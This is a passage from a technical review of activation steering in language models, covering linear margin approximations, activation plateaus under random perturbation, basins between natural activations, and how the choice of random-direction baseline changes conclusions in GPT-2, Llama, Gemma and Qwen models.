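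Suppose the model is about to write token A, which leads token B by a margin of m logits. Let g be the gradient of this margin with respect to the base activation. It points in the direction that increases A's lead fastest, and its length ‖g‖ is the increase per unit of push. For a small push of strength α along a unit vector v, the margin changes by

α (g · v)

If the push comes right before the model computes its scores, g is the difference between the two tokens' rows in W. *FLIP* (2026) derives the same expansion for groups of tokens in vision-language models. For a push at an earlier layer, calculating g also requires the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the remaining layers respond to small changes.

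The most efficient push goes straight against g and flips the choice at α = m/‖g‖. For a random v, whose cosine with g typically has a size of about 1/√d, the change in the margin follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation α‖g‖/√d. The share of random directions that flip the choice is therefore

Q( m√d / (α‖g‖) )

where Q(x) is again the share of a normal curve above x.

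With d = 4,096, ‖g‖ = 1 and m = 2, the aligned direction flips the choice at α = 2, while essentially no random direction does at that strength. The share of random directions that flip it is 2% at α = 64, 16% at α = 128 and 31% at α = 256, and levels off towards 50%. This is the same curve as for the detector without a signal, with an effective threshold of m√d/‖g‖ = 128.

As with the detector, half the random directions give a sharp step and the other half never flip the choice. Of those that do flip it, half need a strength of more than 190. Random and aligned directions therefore produce curves of the same shape, but random directions need a strength larger by a factor on the order of √d. A jump at α = 2 when random directions need about 100 shows that the direction is unusually well aligned with the model's choice. Without that comparison, a sharp jump at α = 2 is not evidence about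 a concept.

Earlier research on image classifiers found the same scaling. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that the random noise needed to flip a linear classifier's label is about √d times as large as the smallest change that flips it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) covers other kinds of noise.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between labels are nearly flat. It also showed that the best combination of k random directions requires only √(d/k) times the smallest change. On networks for recognising digits, objects and photographs, the average strength needed was within 10% of this prediction for values of k down to a hundredth of d. In the example above, using 41 random directions out of 4,096 would reduce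 the strength needed to about 20. A vector optimised within even a small random subspace is therefore no longer a fair random control.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula includes only one competing token, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands. If ten tokens trailed by the same margin and a push affected each independently, the share of random directions that flip the choice would be 21% at α = 64, 82% at α = 128 and 98% at α = 256. The curve would climb much faster and level off near 100%. Real competing tokens have different margins and aren't independent, so these numbers are only an illustration.

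A more serious problem is that g describes the network only near the base activation. If the base activation has a length of 64, a random push at α = 64 turns it by 45°, and the formula predicts that only 2% of directions flip the choice at that size. Nearly all of the rise in the random curve therefore occurs where the approximation may not hold. The formula is more reliable for the concept direction than for the random control, because an aligned push at α = 2 turns the activation by less than 2°.

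Large pushes cause less trouble when they come right before the final normalisation. Rescaling there multiplies every token's score by the same positive number, which can't change their order (as long as the model adds no separate constant to each score). The choice then flips at the strength the formula gives, provided the push is perpendicular to the base activation. Earlier layers have no such guarantee. For a single random direction at d = 4,096, the sufficient condition that Fawzi and colleagues give requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 20,000 times the distance to the boundary. A network with many nonlinear layers after the push could easily violate this.

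The linear approximation also can't produce an activation plateau, since it makes the distance curve a straight line. A plateau has to come from something the approximation leaves out, such as the attention switching described above or a process that cancels small perturbations.

### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive whole response curves, but for a much simpler model. Its vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, and each context contains tokens from only one group. A token is more likely after a context from its own group than after any other. The model assigns each context a vector and multiplies it by W to get the scores, with no layers or normalisation. It reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. The steering vector is a contrastive direction computed from contexts with and without the target concept.

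Under these assumptions, the probability of token z at strength α is

p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where p(z) is its normal probability and the sum runs over all tokens. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the contexts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after the contexts without it. Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with α, and then rescales the total to 1.

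The first law is that most tokens rise in probability, peak and then fall as α increases. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average, but that average keeps rising as high-M tokens become more likely. Suppose one unrelated token has a probability of 90% and M = 0, and two concept tokens have probabilities of 9% and 1%, with M = 1 and M = 2. The token that started at 9% peaks at about 32% when α ≈ 2.25. By α = 5, it has fallen to 6%, and the token that started at 1% has reached 94%. A researcher who tracked only the token with M = 1 might conclude that steering had stopped working.

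The second law is that the combined probability of the concept's tokens always rises with α, following a roughly S-shaped curve. In the example, it rises from 10% to 57% at α = 2, 87% at α = 3 and 99.6% at α = 5.

The third law covers damage to the model's predictions, measured by cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that really comes next. For small α, the increase is

½ · Var(M) · α²

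where Var(M) is the variance of M over the model's predicted tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model sits at the minimum, where the slope is zero. The flat start of this curve is therefore a consequence of training.

The same mathematics applies to a random vector. In this simplified model, pushing along any v multiplies each token's probability by exp(α times the dot product of v with the token's row in W) before rescaling, so those dot products take the place of M. Token probabilities still rise and fall, the tokens with the largest dot products still end up with most of the probability, and the cross-entropy still grows with α². Those top tokens belong to the target concept when the direction is contrastive, but would be an arbitrary collection when it is random. Since a random direction would usually give smaller values of M,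 the same effects would appear at higher strengths.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the laws on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using 12 concepts. The rise and fall of single tokens appeared across models. At α = 200, steering towards "joy" put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. When they steered early layers, however, the most likely tokens were less often related to the concept.

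The S-shape for concepts held less reliably, and the paper describes the prediction as "more often true than false". Curves for "lying" were messier than those for "joy", and at some strengths punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and spoiled the output. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around zero strength in every model. It levelled off at high strength because of normalisation, which the simplified model leaves out and which is why cross-entropy would keep rising there.

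### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, so α mixes two kinds of strength. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated them in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. If c is the cosine between the base activation and the concept direction, the strength needed to raise it to t is

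α = ‖h‖ · ( t · √(1 − c²) / √(1 − t²) − c )

When c = 0, reaching a cosine of 0.7 requires a push about as long as the base activation, and reaching 0.99 requires one seven times as long as the base activation. A response that rose steadily with the cosine would therefore flatten when plotted against α.

The formula also implies that a fixed α turns some tokens' activations more than others, because ‖h‖ varies. Three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length of the last prompt token's activation typically varies by about 8% of its mean, compared with 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. If the average length is 100, a push of 100 turns an activation of length 150 by 34° and one of length 50 by 63°. Even if every activation had a sharp threshold at the same angle, those thresholds would then be spread over a wide range of α. In Llama and Qwen models, the first prompt token's activation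 is often far longer than the rest, so a push that strongly affects other tokens may hardly turn it.

To see where concepts are encoded, Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. For sentiment in short film reviews, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 92.5% accurate with the full activation, 92.4% with its length removed and 53.4% with the length alone, which is close to guessing. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern.

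Length still affected how well the models wrote. At a cosine of 0.7, making the steered activation 20% longer without changing its direction lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of about 1.8, while steering success changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept, though they don't test this directly. Another possible explanation is that extra length damps the later layers' reaction to an unusual input. The next layer reads a normalised copy of the activation, so it computes the same update whatever the length, and that update changes the direction of a longer activation less.

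In their experiments, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference to perplexity when they gave every token the same additive push, but made it much worse at high strength when they chose a separate push for each token to reach the same cosine. They conclude that the spread of angles across tokens matters as well as the average.

This complicates comparisons between concept and random directions at equal α. Suppose both pushes are as long as the base activation. If a concept direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the base activation, the push turns the activation by 36° and makes it 61% longer, compared with 45° and 41% for a random push. Any difference between the two curves could come partly from these unequal changes in angle and length.

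Pushes matched for both angle and length can still have different effects. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva kept the activation's length and its cosine with the concept fixed, and varied the direction of the remaining part. Random directions raised perplexity least, directions along which real activations vary most raised it fastest, and concept directions from other datasets fell in between. The network is therefore more sensitive along some axes than others, and an isotropic random direction, which spreads evenly over all of them, has comparatively little effect.

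## Experiments on internal activations: plateaus under random perturbation

Random perturbations produce activation plateaus and thresholds in GPT-2 and in newer language models. The response curve is flat around activations that a model computed from real text, and usually much less flat around artificial ones. A plateau therefore depends mainly on the activation being perturbed, so finding one along a concept direction reveals little about the concept.

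### The same push from two starting points

Heimersheim and Mendel worked with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model whose activations contain 768 numbers. They gave it ten-token snippets of web text and perturbed the last token's activation just before the second layer. Some runs started from the real activation, and others from a random one drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. In both cases, they rotated the activation towards other random points while keeping its length fixed.

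The KL divergence barely changed until a real activation had been rotated by about 40°, but it began to rise immediately when the rotation started from a random activation. A 40° rotation is large, moving the activation by 68% of its own length.

Some of that flatness comes from using KL divergence as the measure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports a step-like KL curve even for perturbations at the end of the network, where the activation only has to be converted into token probabilities. But Heimersheim and Mendel found the same contrast between real and random starting points when measuring the distance between late-layer activations, which doesn't have this problem.

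Rotation alone can also bend a curve. Suppose a linear network amplifies the base activation's direction five times as much as a random direction and maps the two to perpendicular outputs. The late-layer distance would then grow 2.6 times as much between 30° and 40° as over the first 10°, which could be mistaken for the end of a plateau. If a random base activation got no extra amplification, its curve would be nearly straight, so a linear network could produce part of the contrast.

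Straight pushes avoid this because in a linear network they always give a straight distance curve. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* used straight pushes in GPT-2 small, from real activations with a typical length of about 56 towards random points. On average, the slope of the distance curve had changed by 10% by the time the push reached a length of 15, and the curve was steepest at about 26. Before the bend, the curve rose gently in a straight line, so "plateau" slightly overstates how flat these curves are, but they do bend even though no concept was involved.

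Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. For Gemma-2-9B, they plotted the median response to ten isotropic random directions alongside the responses to two concept directions, wealth and gender. All three curves start from the same real activations, and the random curve generally stays below the other two. The plateau ends sooner along the concept directions, but it also appears along random ones, so the concept directions don't cause it.

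### The error-correction prediction

Heimersheim and Mendel tested a prediction about superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If GPT-2 small represents 20,000 features in such a space, their directions must overlap, and each active feature will slightly disturb the readings of others. These disturbances could build up from layer to layer, so a network that computes with features in superposition should need some way to remove them. Small perturbations of any kind should then have little effect on the output.

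A calculation shows how this could produce a plateau under random pushes. Suppose the network ignores any feature whose reading is below 1. A push straight along a feature's direction reaches that cutoff at a length of 1, but a random push of length L changes a typical reading by only L/√768, or about L/28. If all 20,000 features start at zero, the expected number that a random push switches on is less than one at a length of 7, about 56 at a length of 10 and nearly 480 at a length of 14. The response is therefore flat at first and then climbs steeply, even though the push isn't aimed at any particular feature.

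In this account, the starting point matters because a real activation has few active features, perhaps 100 by Heimersheim and Mendel's estimate, and the rest are well below the cutoff. A random activation is like the result of a very long random push. Many of its readings are already near the cutoff, so even a small further push will switch some features on and others off.

In a comment on their post, the researcher Lawrence Chan objected that the results provide little evidence about superposition. Chan argued that plateaus should appear in any model that behaves correctly and reads information along particular directions, because many slightly different inputs have the same right answer. For example, a model may see one exam question after several different sets of worked examples, which lead to similar but not identical activations. If it answers correctly each time, its output can't be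 very sensitive to the differences. A random activation doesn't correspond to any input, so nothing in training required the model to be stable there.

Heimersheim agreed that the experiments couldn't separate superposition from its alternatives, but replied that Chan had explained why a good model would resist perturbations, but not how. One possibility was that the perturbation survives to the end and the final conversion to probabilities hides it. To test this, he perturbed the activations at the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between real and random directions disappeared. The layers in between must therefore contribute, and he concluded that some kind of error correction was still necessary.

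These positions are compatible. Chan explains why training would produce stability, and Heimersheim's reply is about the mechanism behind it. If "error correction" means only that later layers shrink small perturbations, the experiments support it well, but the experiments don't show that superposition is the reason. Neither account gives a special role to the concept a researcher is pushing the activations towards.

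### Untrained models have no plateaus

An untrained transformer already has normalisation, attention and many nonlinear layers, so it would also have plateaus if these were enough to produce them. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They replaced the activation after the first layer with a blend of activations from two prompts, shifted the blend from one prompt to the other in 50 steps, and measured the distance at the last layer.

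In trained models, the median curve over 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts was flat near the first prompt, jumped near the middle, and was flat again near the second. In randomly initialised models, it was nearly straight. The jump became sharper as training progressed and was sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues describe the activation space of a trained model as divided into stable regions, within which the output changes little.

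These curves flatten at the end because the blended activation is now close to a second real activation, which has its own stable region. The flattening resembles saturation but has a different cause. A random perturbation usually doesn't lead to another real activation. These experiments therefore support the claim that training creates stability around real activations, but they don't directly test random directions.

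The jump also depends on the pair of prompts. In Qwen2-0.5B, moving from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same sentence ending in "was in" gave a sharp jump. Moving from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line. Janiak and colleagues suggest that similar prompts lie within one region. Each curve shows distance as a fraction of its own final value, so a small movement that stays on the gentle slope around the starting point should appear as a straight line. In larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker, perhaps because those models distinguish similar prompts more finely.

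Between dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, while the output seemed to cross only one boundary. (Gates are units that control how much of a signal passes through a feed-forward step.) A sharp jump in the output therefore doesn't mean that only one gate has changed.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B when they rotated activations instead of blending them, so the exception may depend on the method or on the version of Gemma.

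### Plateaus build up in the feed-forward layers

Researchers later found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer relative of GPT-2 small, form gradually across layers. They again blended the activations of two prompts, which this time differed only in their last token, and recorded the result after every layer. Each layer flattened the ends of the curve a little more and steepened the middle. The number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement mattered more than the perturbation's location in the network.

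Small effects in each layer can compound into a sharp jump, even if no single layer has a sharp threshold. Let t be the position between the two prompts, from 0 to 1, and suppose each layer changes it to 3t² − 2t³, a gentle S-shaped curve. A point that starts 30% of the way across is at 22% after one layer and 0.5% after four. One that starts at 45% is still at 26% after four layers but falls to 0.1% after eight. Points beyond the middle move towards the other end in the same way.

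To find out which part of each layer caused the plateaus, the researchers froze one component at a time, fixing its output at the average over the whole blend. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, while freezing the feed-forward steps removed the plateaus entirely. Attention therefore wasn't the main cause here, although its softmax can in principle produce a flat stretch and a jump. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute error correction mainly to feed-forward layers, based partly on their own observations.

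The feed-forward steps were most sensitive to their input at the jump, where neurons also switched on or off most often for a given amount of movement. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves. But its developers made it by fine-tuning the ordinary model, so other parts of the network may have learned to do what LayerNorm had done. A model trained from the start without normalisation would be a cleaner test.

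Plateaus might also arise because each layer cancels part of what the previous layer added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such cancellation in five of seven model families (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*). In those families, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Like plateaus, the cancellation comes from training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21%.

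But cancellation of this kind can't be the general explanation for plateaus, because GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus without it. The cancellation also grows roughly in proportion to what the previous layer wrote. A layer that removed a fifth of every perturbation would make the response curve less steep but leave it straight. A plateau requires a correction that removes most of a small perturbation but little of a large one.

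Perturbations can also fade more gradually. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concept vectors into Llama 3.1 8B and found that the residual stream drifted back towards its normal state over later layers. This is consistent with error correction, but showing that the recovery doesn't depend on the concept would require testing random vectors.

### Artificial activations as a control

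*Evaluating Synthetic Activations* examined what a base activation might need in order to have a plateau. It used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In GPT-2 small, real activations that the SAE rebuilt well used about 21 directions on average.

The experimenters made artificial activations by replacing each of these directions with another that is active about as often, while keeping the amounts the same. In a second version, they also tried to preserve the angles between the strongest direction and the others. They then pushed all the activations towards random points and recorded how far each could move before the late-layer distance passed 20.

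Real activations had the flattest plateaus, and the first artificial kind had the least flat. Plateaus for the second kind were about as flat as those for random activations with matched mean and covariance. Real activations kept their plateaus after passing through the SAE, so poor reconstruction by the SAE doesn't explain the difference.

This counts against the simplest version of the error-correction account. If a plateau required only a few active features and the rest inactive, these artificial activations should have had plateaus as pronounced as those of real activations. Either the SAE's directions aren't the features the model uses, or the model is stable only around combinations of features that occur in real text. The second explanation follows from Chan's argument, since a random combination of features may not correspond to any input.

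Finlayson and colleagues used stricter controls in three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They made "Gaussian" activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and "shuffled" activations by taking each number in the vector from a different real activation. Shuffling preserves how much each number varies but destroys the relationships between the numbers.

They measured speed, meaning how far the output of a block of layers moves per degree of rotation in the input. A plateau is a stretch of low speed. For a single layer, speed was similar around natural and synthetic activations, and synthetic activations could also lie in a low-speed region over several layers. This complicates the GPT-2 result, in which random activations had no plateau. The GPT-2 experiments measured the effect across nearly the whole network, so small differences per layer had more layers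 over which to accumulate, but the models and measures also differ.

Finlayson and colleagues found a clearer difference between natural and synthetic activations when they followed a circle from one activation to another. Between two natural activations, the speed usually rose to a peak and then fell, so each activation had its own basin, with a barrier between them. Two synthetic activations generally shared one basin. This result is harder to explain as a side effect of rotation, because a linear network can't produce two separate low points less than 180° apart on the same circle.

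To measure how well barrier height separates natural from synthetic activations, they computed it for 128 new pairs of natural activations and compared the results with those for synthetic pairs. They counted the height as zero when both activations in a pair shared a basin. They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

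| Model | AUROC, natural against Gaussian | AUROC, natural against shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

Even in the worst case, the natural pair would have the higher barrier in about 94 of 100 such comparisons. The Gaussian activations match the mean and covariance of real ones, so the barriers must depend on some finer structure that training has made important, but they need not depend on any particular concept. A model that predicts well has to distinguish between two natural activations because they come from different pieces of text and usually require different predictions, whereas Gaussian activations don't require any particular prediction.

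Synthetic activations also became more like natural ones as they passed through the network. At many layers they initially shrank, whereas natural activations usually grow slightly from layer to layer. After more layers, the synthetic activations' growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the network moving unusual activations back towards regions typical of natural ones, which would explain why models often keep writing coherent text after a moderate perturbation.

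### Steering as a move between basins

On this view, steering works by carrying an activation over a barrier into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues first tested this on refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using a contrastive direction computed from harmful and harmless requests. Many of the activations had two basins along this direction. Activations from the model's answer to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one basin, and activations from its refusal to explain how to poison someone lay in the other. Moving only the first token's activation in the harmless answer into the refusal basin made the model refuse. The later tokens' activations then fell in the refusal basin too, as expected, since by then the model was continuing a refusal.

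They also tested whether basins could predict how far to push an activation. In Llama 3.1, they pushed activations along a direction from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that its activation landed at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. On English Wikipedia text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 69.1% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best fixed strength. On other web text, the figures were 77.9% and 74.8%. The fixed strength had been tuned on Wikipedia, so the larger gain on unfamiliar text suggests that the basins help locate the threshold.

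That is good evidence that basins affect behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the refusal or Chinese direction has a dedicated switch, because there are also barriers between randomly chosen pairs of natural activations. A contrastive direction leads from one group of natural activations towards another, so a researcher should expect a flat stretch and then a jump at a barrier, whatever concept the direction represents. The concept helps to determine which basin lies on the other side, and therefore what the model writes next.

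The other designs are even less informative about named concepts. Comparing real with random base activations shows where plateaus occur, and comparing trained with untrained models shows that plateaus are learned. But a trained model has a plateau around a real activation regardless of which direction is tested, so the plateau will appear in the response curves for refusal, for Chinese, and for a direction with no meaning.

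## Experiments comparing kinds of random direction

Trained models have plateaus around real activations whichever direction researchers push the activations in, so the informative differences between directions are how soon the plateau ends and how strongly the model responds after that. Researchers judge these differences by comparing with a random direction, which they can draw in several ways. Two findings about GPT-2 small largely disappeared when researchers changed how they drew the random direction.

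### Five kinds of random direction

The simplest kind is the isotropic random direction, z / ‖z‖, where z is a vector of d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. It does not account for real activations varying far more along some axes than others.

To imitate real activations, researchers compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. They then draw artificial activations

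g = μ + Lz

where L is a matrix chosen so that LLᵀ = Σ. But g is a point in activation space, and turning it into a direction means subtracting another point. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim showed that the choice of that other point matters. They compared the directions below, where a is the base activation, g₁ and g₂ are artificial activations, and x₁ and x₂ are real activations from other text.

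| Direction | Formula (before rescaling to length 1) | Subtracts the base activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | z | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | g₁ − a | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | g₁ − g₂ | No |
| Real-activation difference | x₁ − a | Yes |
| Real-activation mixture | x₁ − x₂ | No |

The names are slightly confusing, because a "mixture" is also a difference between two activations, neither of which is the base activation. In a covariance-matched mixture the mean cancels, leaving L(z₁ − z₂), which varies along the same axes as real activations. If activations are sums of feature directions, a real-activation mixture is also a sum of feature directions, but some have negative coefficients, which may have no meaning in the model.

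The random-difference direction that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use is an average of P = 30 real-activation mixtures:

(1/P) Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)

The formula for contrastive directions is the same, except that xᵢ and xᵢ′ come from prompts that differ in one concept, so random differences match contrastive directions much more closely than isotropic noise does.

The choice of baseline can matter a lot even if no concepts are involved. Suppose 77 of GPT-2 small's 768 axes contain 90% of the variance, and the later layers respond only to those 77. About 10% of the squared length of an isotropic push lies along them, compared with about 90% for a covariance-matched mixture. For small pushes, KL divergence grows with the square of the strength, so the covariance-matched push has about nine times the effect at the same strength, or the same effect at about a third of the strength. Almost any direction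 computed from real activations would therefore look unusually effective compared with an isotropic baseline.

Real models may be like this. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of a random perturbation lies in directions where small changes don't affect the output. If that is a share of squared length, the part that does affect the output is only 24–37% as long as the full perturbation. An isotropic perturbation would then need to be roughly three to four times as strong as one lying entirely in the responsive directions to have the same effect.

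### Pushing towards real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel wanted to know whether pushing along a feature ends the plateau sooner than pushing in a random direction. They had no confirmed feature directions, so they used differences between two real activations instead. They estimated that such a difference involves a couple of hundred features, whereas a random push is spread over thousands. If changes to a feature have little effect below some cutoff, the more concentrated push should pass that cutoff at a lower strength.

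The results matched this prediction. Starting from the same real activation, KL divergence rose earlier along real-activation differences than along covariance-matched differences, for both straight pushes and rotations. Isotropic directions had much less effect than covariance-matched ones, so Heimersheim and Mendel rejected them as a baseline.

They also recorded the threshold for each direction, the angle at which KL divergence passed 0.5. The threshold separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though less cleanly than the curves had seemed to. In a further test, they measured the threshold for blends of one real target and two random ones in different proportions. It appeared to be lowest at the pure real target. This may not hold in general, because the test covered only two random directions in a 768-dimensional space. They expected a wider search to find other directions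 in which the threshold kept falling.

### The subtracted activation

Both of the directions in that comparison subtract the base activation. If a push along x₁ − a covers a fraction t of the distance to x₁, the result is

a + t(x₁ − a) = (1 − t)a + t·x₁

At t = 0.4, only 60% of the original activation remains. A mixture push gives a + t(x₁ − x₂), which adds to the original activation without scaling it down.

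Suppose all activations have length 100 and any two have a cosine of 0.5. A push of length 40 along a difference turns the activation by 23° and makes it 13% shorter. The same push along a mixture turns it by 22° and makes it 8% longer. The angles are almost the same but the lengths differ, and Aparin and Gaintseva found that longer steered activations damage a model's predictions less.

Lee and Heimersheim perturbed layer 6 activations at every token position, using about 2 million tokens. Average KL divergence was higher for differences than for mixtures, whether they used real or artificial activations, and a rerun on 15 million tokens gave the same result. Once they left out the base activation, real and covariance-matched directions had nearly the same effect, so most of the special sensitivity to real directions disappeared.

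In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he was "less confident" in this result and that the choice of baseline might largely explain it.

But the subtraction can't fully explain the gap between the real and artificial directions. Both of the original directions subtract a, so subtraction alone should raise both curves without separating them.

One possible explanation is that the directions lead to different kinds of endpoint. At t = 1, a real-activation difference reaches another real activation, where the model would normally make a different prediction. A covariance-matched difference reaches an artificial point, and a mixture doesn't lead to any particular activation. Consistent with this explanation, Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between natural activations but mostly not between synthetic ones.

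The rotation experiments also fit this explanation. In a rotation, only the part of the direction perpendicular to a has an effect, so subtracting a changes nothing. Heimersheim and Mendel still saw the same gap with rotations, and a rotation towards x₁ still passes through a rescaled copy of x₁. The destination doesn't have to match a real activation exactly: in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, pushes towards an SAE's reconstruction of a real activation produced a jump only slightly later than pushes towards the activation itself.

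The size of the confound also depends on the layer. In Lee's forum write-up (2024), differences again had more effect than mixtures on KL divergence when the push was at layer 2, but hardly more effect on late-layer distance.

### SAE errors against isotropic noise

SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested how much the errors matter by replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions raised KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The reconstructions are also shorter than the originals, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. Gurnee called the errors "pathological", and Lee and Heimersheim write that the finding "puzzled the interpretability community".

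Gurnee's random points were isotropic, which Gurnee suggested might be the problem. If a model did not respond to half of its dimensions, half of a random error's squared length would lie in those dimensions, and the error would cause about half the KL divergence of an error of the same length confined to the other dimensions. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 2.2 would arise if the model responded to 45% of its dimensions, and a ratio of 4.5 if it responded to 22%.

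Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the original comparison and repeated it with both kinds of mixture. The KL divergence of the reconstructions was now generally close to the baseline, and at layer 6 it nearly equaled that of covariance-matched mixtures. At other layers the reconstructions were sometimes more harmful than those mixtures and sometimes less, and this variation remains unexplained. SAE errors are worse than isotropic noise, but so is a typical difference between two unrelated pieces of text when scaled to the same length.

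The same weakness affects evidence that SAE directions are special. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey removed or doubled single SAE features in a four-layer transformer and measured the increase in loss. The preliminary results suggested that these features influence the model more than random perturbations do, but Lindsey noted that an isotropic control was arguably weak and also tried stronger ones. Removing a feature had a much larger effect than doubling it, although both move the activation the same distance along the same line. This resembles the confound above, because taking away something already present disturbs the model more than adding to it.

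Lee and Heimersheim perturbed activations along SAE features that were inactive in the text. For every SAE they tried, these directions had larger effects than isotropic random directions. Whether they also had larger effects than covariance-matched mixtures depended on the SAE. Directions from SAEs that use fewer features per activation had larger effects, perhaps only because, as Lee suggests in the write-up, they align more closely with the axes of greatest variance.

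They also tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's predictions as well as, or instead of, the activation. Pushes along the reconstruction errors of these SAEs had little effect up to a length of about 50, and then KL divergence rose sharply. Training rewarded these SAEs for making errors that barely change the predictions, so one would expect a long flat stretch, even though it would look like a mechanism with a threshold by the graded-response criterion.

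*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) still uses isotropic controls in testing whether models can report where in the input a vector was injected. With 200 isotropic directions for each of three random seeds, the models located the injection in at most 6.7% of trials, far less often than with concept vectors. The paper concludes that the models respond to what was injected and not merely to a disturbance. That may be true, but an isotropic vector of equal length probably disturbs the model less than a concept vector does, so covariance-matched mixtures would have been a harder test.

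### Contrastive directions against random differences

In 2026 researchers applied the better baseline to contrastive directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. The directions ran from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female, and each came from thirty matched prompts per side. The researchers took activations from ten new prompts on one side, such as English sentences, and rotated them towards the other. For comparison, they rotated the same activations along differences between randomly chosen web texts and along SAE directions.

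The plateau ended at much smaller angles along the contrastive directions than along the random differences. SAE directions mostly behaved like the random ones, whether the experimenters chose features that were active on the prompt, features typical of the other side, or features at random. (Later tests with mixtures of directions suggest that the model does treat some SAE directions specially.)

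In Gemma, the gap between the English–Mandarin contrastive direction and random directions remained when the experimenters used straight pushes, which let the activation's length change, and when they measured KL divergence or cosine distance. Pushing at layer 8 instead of layer 2 made the plateaus weaker, but the contrastive direction still differed noticeably from the random ones.

In Qwen, the output text also began to change at about the angle where the plateau ended. The share of Mandarin tokens peaked at about 80% after a rotation of about 20°, close to where the internal response peaked. These figures are for one direction in one model, and the experimenters say that the effectiveness of steering varies with the input and the concept.

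This is better evidence than a comparison with isotropic noise, but the region the activation moves towards could still explain part of the effect. Rotating an English activation towards Mandarin moves it towards a region full of real activations, which isn't true of moving it along the difference between two random texts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim partly address this by starting from 30 snippets of ordinary web text instead of prompts from one side of the contrast. Their wealth and gender directions still had a stronger effect than random directions, but the random directions were isotropic, so the variance of real activations remains a possible explanation.

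Another control keeps the contrastive prompts and scrambles the concept. *SteerCheck* (2026) flips the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging:

(1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The prompts and the number of pairs stay the same, but the concept no longer adds up consistently. It doesn't vanish either. Suppose each difference consists of a shared concept part and an unrelated part twice as long. Random signs shrink both parts by a similar factor, and rescaling to length 1 then undoes the shrinkage. About a third of the resulting directions would have a cosine of more than 0.4 with the concept, forwards or backwards, compared with a typical 0.016 for an isotropic direction in 4,096 dimensions. A control like this could produce a low threshold because it still contains the concept.

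### Where the threshold is, and what averages hide

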